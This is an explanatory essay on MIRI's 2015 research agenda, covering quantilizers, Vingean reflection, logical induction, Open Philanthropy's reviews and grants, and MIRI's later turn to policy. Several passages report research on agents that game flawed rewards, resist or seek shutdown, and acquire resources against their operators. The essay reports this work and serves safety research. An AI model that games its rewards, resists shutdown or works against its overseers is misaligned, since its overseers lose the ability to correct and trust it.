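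Fallenstein and Kumar illustrated this with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but may replace itself with any version that it has proved safe. To show that the first version is safe through ten updates, the proof assumes ten nested infinities. Each update leaves one fewer to cover, so the next version's proof needs one fewer infinity. A single theorem covers any number of updates, provided that, for every number, that many nested infinities exist.

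The software produces these theorems automatically for a wide range of statements, and HOL4 checks every step. An older theorem prover, Milawa, could also replace its own proof checker, but the new checker could accept only what the old one could already prove. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped their approach would allow stronger checkers, as long as everything those checkers accepted was true.

They built neither the operating system nor any agent that replaces itself, and left such a system to future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) named toy agents inside HOL as the next goal, which the FLI grant would support. In July 2016 Jack Gallagher was still building a simple simulated world in HOL for such agents.

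Fallenstein had also wanted to find the engineering problems, since theory alone might be misleading. The most important one came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition apply to many types of object. Earlier theory had not made this problem obvious. Finding it was useful, though it concerns proof checkers more than AI systems. MIRI's researchers disagreed about what else real-world Vingean reflection would require.

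### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers are the easiest of the 2015 results to connect with practical AI. They are meant to address the problem that an agent told to maximise something will ignore whatever its designers forgot to mention. In Taylor's example, an agent told to make money on the stock market takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights. With q = 1 it imitates the person. As q approaches 0 it behaves increasingly like a maximiser restricted to actions a person might take.

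Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It never chooses the others. For every action, then, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be some hidden cost that the designers left out, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

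Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and this bound holds even if the cost function is unknown.

If q = 0.01 and people doing the job cause a $10 billion disaster once in a million attempts, their expected cost is $10,000 per attempt. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1 million, or one disaster in 10,000 attempts. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because the action it ranks highest could be a disastrous one. But the guarantee depends on disasters being rare in the base distribution. If people caused the disaster once in 100 attempts, the bound would allow the quantilizer to cause it every time.

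MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also noted that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions. Two separate choices with q = 0.01 can make a harmful combination of actions 10,000 times as likely, rather than 100 times. Treating the whole series as a single choice restores the limit of 100, but the agent then has to plan everything in advance.

Ordinary actions can also cause trouble if some have very large hidden harms and others have very large hidden benefits. Suppose one action in 100 does $1 billion of hidden damage and another does $1 billion of hidden good, so the effects cancel out on average. If the harmful action happens to make up the entire top 1%, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it every time. The bound on costs still holds, but the benefits that offset the harm in the base distribution are lost. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey, whom MIRI had hired in 2016, argued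 that hidden effects probably can be this large in either direction for fully general tasks, in which case only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a robot that was meant to hop forward got its reward for leaning forward. The agents that maximised reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a driving task and a pinball game. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this overstates the result, since imitation was one of the baselines. Pinball was also the only task that met the conditions of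 Taylor's guarantee, so the theory did not predict where the method would beat imitation.

Developers now often train chatbots with a penalty for moving too far from a base model, and a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* pointed out that this resembles a quantilizer. But the penalty limits the average departure from the base model, while a quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can increase. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

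### The other items in the post

The corrigibility paper was a 2014 report that MIRI presented at a workshop in January 2015. It examined whether any goals would make an agent accept being shut down without trying to cause or prevent the shutdown, and reported none that fully worked. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, based on 2015 research, used a simple mathematical model to show why agents with very different aims would tend to acquire resources. This supports the appeal's warning that capable systems might treat their operators as adversaries, at least for agents that resemble the model.

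Some of the year's work on decision theory produced negative results. MIRI was studying agents that choose by proving what would follow from each action, and needed a sound way for them to reason about actions they would not take. Garrabrant suggested that proof lengths might provide one, but Sam Eisenstat disproved both versions of the conjecture.

Katja Grace wrote two historical case studies for MIRI about people who tried early on to reduce the risks of a new technology. One covers the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering, and the other covers the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep nuclear research secret.

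### From idealised agents to real ones

A correct proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. How much this helps an engineer depends partly on whether the result describes a problem or a solution. If a problem remains even when agents have unlimited computing power, faster computers alone will not remove it. Fallenstein and colleagues similarly argued that studying perfect reasoners can help separate the difficulties caused by limited computing power from those caused by being part of the world. A solution that relies on unlimited computing power is harder to apply to real machines, which don't have it.

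Problems may not transfer either. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that demands proof before it acts, but engineers routinely trust new software because it has passed many tests, and an AI system might judge its successor the same way. Tests can miss what a more capable successor would do in an unfamiliar situation, so there is still a reason to want something stronger, though not necessarily a formal proof. Even a proof would cover only the definition of safety that someone had written down.

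Andrew Critch extended one of MIRI's results about ideal agents to agents with limited computing power. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. MIRI had already shown that programs able to read each other's code could cooperate without being exploitable, but those programs had no limits on their reasoning. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and used it to show that they can cooperate too, as MIRI had expected. The December post mentioned this only as promising work for a coming paper, which appeared in early 2016. This kind of cooperation still requires agents that can read each other's code and decide what to do by searching for proofs about it, which is not how neural networks normally choose their actions.

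## How MIRI and outside reviewers graded the research

### MIRI's own grades

MIRI graded its yearly progress in each area of the agenda against its expectations. It published the 2015 grades in July 2016 and the 2016 grades in March 2017.

| Area | 2015 expected | 2015 achieved | 2016 expected | 2016 achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
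| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

MIRI did not define the grades, so they can't show how it compared with other research groups. They also measure progress on problems MIRI chose, which is not the same as making AI safer. They are more useful for showing where MIRI fell short of its own hopes, as it did on error tolerance in both years. A group that only wanted to impress donors would probably have graded that work more kindly.

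MIRI suggested that corrigibility might be harder than it had thought, or might have to wait for better theories of logical uncertainty. In 2016 it planned to do more on error tolerance and value specification but made less progress than expected on both, partly because its researchers spent so much time writing up results. According to MIRI, Soares considered this one of its main mistakes that year.

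Hindsight may partly explain the "sizable" grade for 2015. MIRI thought its most important advance was probably splitting logical uncertainty into two smaller problems, consistency and learning from patterns. It made this split in late 2015 and the very beginning of 2016, so the December appeal could hardly have reported it. By the time MIRI published the grade, it also had an unannounced method that solved both problems at once.

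MIRI wrote in 2017 that there had been no major advance in Vingean reflection for many years before 2016. The last big step was perhaps an idea that Fallenstein proposed in late 2012, which the 2015 HOL paper implemented in software.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2015 MIRI had said it was looking for ways to get public feedback from independent researchers, and a year later this was still on its list of unfinished goals. Open Philanthropy supplied some in September 2016, after a long investigation into whether to fund MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for especially noteworthy work from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five items:

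- the HOL paper
- an unpublished draft, "Optimal Predictors", by the research associate Vanessa Kosoy, on how best to estimate quantities that take too long to compute
- *Inductive Coherence*, on keeping probabilities logically consistent
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from patterns
- logical induction, the method that combined the aims of the previous two papers, which MIRI had not yet written up

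Of the five items, only the HOL paper appears by name in the December appeal. MIRI mentioned Kosoy there as one of three associates producing "a string of promising results" on its forum. The papers on consistency and patterns came out in April 2016. The five items did not include reflective oracles, the Benford test or quantilizers, and none dealt with error tolerance or value specification. This was partly because Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. It wanted to know what new hires could achieve, and to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write.

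The other technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers reviewed each written item, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked for secrecy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The process ended with a day-long meeting.

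All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took a different approach from MIRI's. They may have been inclined to prefer their own approach, but few other people had thought about the subject deeply enough to judge.

### Progress, and what Soares predicted

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked Soares how he thought they would go. He later published his forecasts, with replies to the reviewers, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

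| Item | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (good / "meh" / bad) | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% / 65% / 25% | Technically impressive |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Unimpressive, with problems in the main proof |

Soares got the general tone right but underrated the HOL paper. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The reviewer also noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar had not built a proof-checking program inside HOL, which a self-updating system would seem to need. Soares agreed, adding that MIRI did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers and mainly hoped to nudge developers of verification tools towards systems that change over time.

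He had also written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. An outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* then found several problems in the proof of its main result and concluded that nobody could establish the proof's validity as written, but suspected it was fixable. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a standard forecasting method. Soares had a better answer to that question, because the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail.

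Soares agreed that neither of the April papers was "particularly compelling on its own", but he was interested in the apparent conflict between their methods. He had counted the two papers as a single result when he listed MIRI's best work, and a reviewer judging only one of them could easily have missed the conflict.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda. Summarizing its advisers' discussion, it compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. The comparison became the best-known line of the review. It understates MIRI's total output because it covers only the reviewed items, but MIRI had six researchers and had chosen those items as some of its best work.

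MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. That may well be true, but it gives donors little way to tell a misunderstood research group from an unproductive one. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

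Yudkowsky had a more specific reason to discount the reviews. He expected that any technique people could use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, which a reviewer would think anyone could have come up with. Where MIRI's solutions looked difficult, he thought its researchers were "flailing around". By that standard, the technical skill that reviewers admired in the HOL paper counted little in its favor.

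### Relevance, and the $500,000 grant

The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making advanced AI safe. Some thought solving them could help but would be hard. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

An adviser who reviewed the HOL paper doubted that Löb's theorem would seriously trouble practical systems, and Soares mostly agreed. He thought his real disagreement with the advisers was about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change what kind of AI was built first.

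Another criticism was that some guarantees hold only eventually. An adviser pointed out that a system could satisfy the definition in *Inductive Coherence* and still, with a limited computing budget, assign certainty to statements it had not proved. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Soares thought this was good research but expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway.

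Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it, mainly because it had doubts about the research. It still gave $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its own judgement, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. His work with MIRI could have given him either a better understanding or a friendlier view. Open Philanthropy expected the money to bring more people into AI safety, and it had higher hopes for a new machine learning research agenda that Taylor was leading.

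Open Philanthropy gave part of the grant to reward MIRI for what it had already done. It credited MIRI with writing in depth about how to give AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. It also wanted to compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. But it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

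MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. The grant was nevertheless the largest it had ever received.

### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

*Logical Induction*, released in September 2016, was MIRI's main answer to the critics. The method treats the probability a reasoner gives a mathematical statement as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner prices "this calculation outputs 3" and "this calculation outputs 7" at 60 cents each, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and never owe more than $1, because at most one of the statements is true. If the reasoner charges 20 cents for each claim that some distant digit of π is a 5, when only a tenth of such claims have come true, a trader can profit by selling those as well. Garrabrant's team constructed an algorithm whose prices no reasonably fast trading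 program can exploit, meaning no such program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In the long run, its probabilities therefore have to be logically consistent and match patterns such as the frequency of 5s in π.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only "in the long run", with no deadline, so the adviser's objection to eventual guarantees applies here too. But as theory it went well beyond the papers that Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had seen. It also gave MIRI a reasoner that can hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox, so the grade for Vingean reflection rose in a year when MIRI had planned to neglect the subject.

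In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The grant came sooner and was larger than Open Philanthropy had planned. It attributed the change mostly to a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone like that who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

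On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". It had, however, become more confident that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable, and it thought that chance was worth paying for. The 2017 grant is therefore much better evidence for logical induction than for the agenda as a whole, though it lends some support to Soares's claim that the unimpressive papers of April 2016 had been steps towards something.

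### From research to public warnings

Despite the size of the grant, MIRI soon moved on from the agenda. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was not discussing the 2015 agenda, though people sometimes apply his verdict to it. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it.

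MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its reasons were that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that it had been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the risk of extinction after the release of ChatGPT. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any alternative.

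In the announcement, MIRI also graded the research more harshly than in any of the annual reviews, saying that not much progress had been made on alignment anywhere, "including at MIRI", relative to what was needed. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and that officials and AI companies lacked strong technical arguments more than philosophical ones. In December 2024 MIRI repeated that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

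In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. That December, MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. By then it was spending about $7.1 million a year, nearly four times its 2016 budget, and only a small part of its work was still technical alignment research. The fundraiser also brought back donation matching. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered up to $1.6 million that MIRI would receive only if other donors gave as much. Small donors could therefore bring in grant money that MIRI would not otherwise have received, which avoids the main objection to its earlier matches.

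The 2025 drive raised $3.4 million, including the full match. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reported another $12.9 million: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation had long supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Together with the drive, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They are far larger than anything MIRI raised for the 2015 research, but they are weak evidence of what donors now think of that research because MIRI's plan had changed.

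MIRI has continued in this direction. In September 2026, its updates page listed policy memos, a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a giveaway of 1,000 copies of the book. Soares, now MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement because he believes AI could cause human extinction within the next decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). In the 2015 appeal, he wrote that smarter-than-human AI might be 50 years or more away.

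### The advisers' 20-year condition

The 20-year period in the advisers' judgement ends in 2036. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Today's leading models are built with deep learning, so the main uncertainty is timing.

In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to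 3 times the historical rate.

These forecasts change quickly. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. But even if the November forecast is eight years too early, the systems it describes would still arrive before 2036.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more cautious, arguing that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests. On this view, a change as large as the industrial revolution could take until well after 2036. Yet they too call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The advisers' scenario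 therefore looks likely if judged by what AI can do, but less certain if judged by how much the world has changed.

That does not prove the advisers right about the research, which could still turn out to be useful even if their condition holds. So far, though, MIRI's own account gives little reason to expect that it will. MIRI blames slow progress, while the advisers mostly doubted that it was working on the right problems, and both could be correct.

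Soares's hope that basic research might change what kind of AI came first has not come true. Deep learning became the dominant approach, and developers still have only a limited understanding of how their systems reason. Nobody has settled whether people can align much smarter systems without understanding how they reason. MIRI still thinks they can't, which is a large part of why it now campaigns to stop anyone from building such systems.
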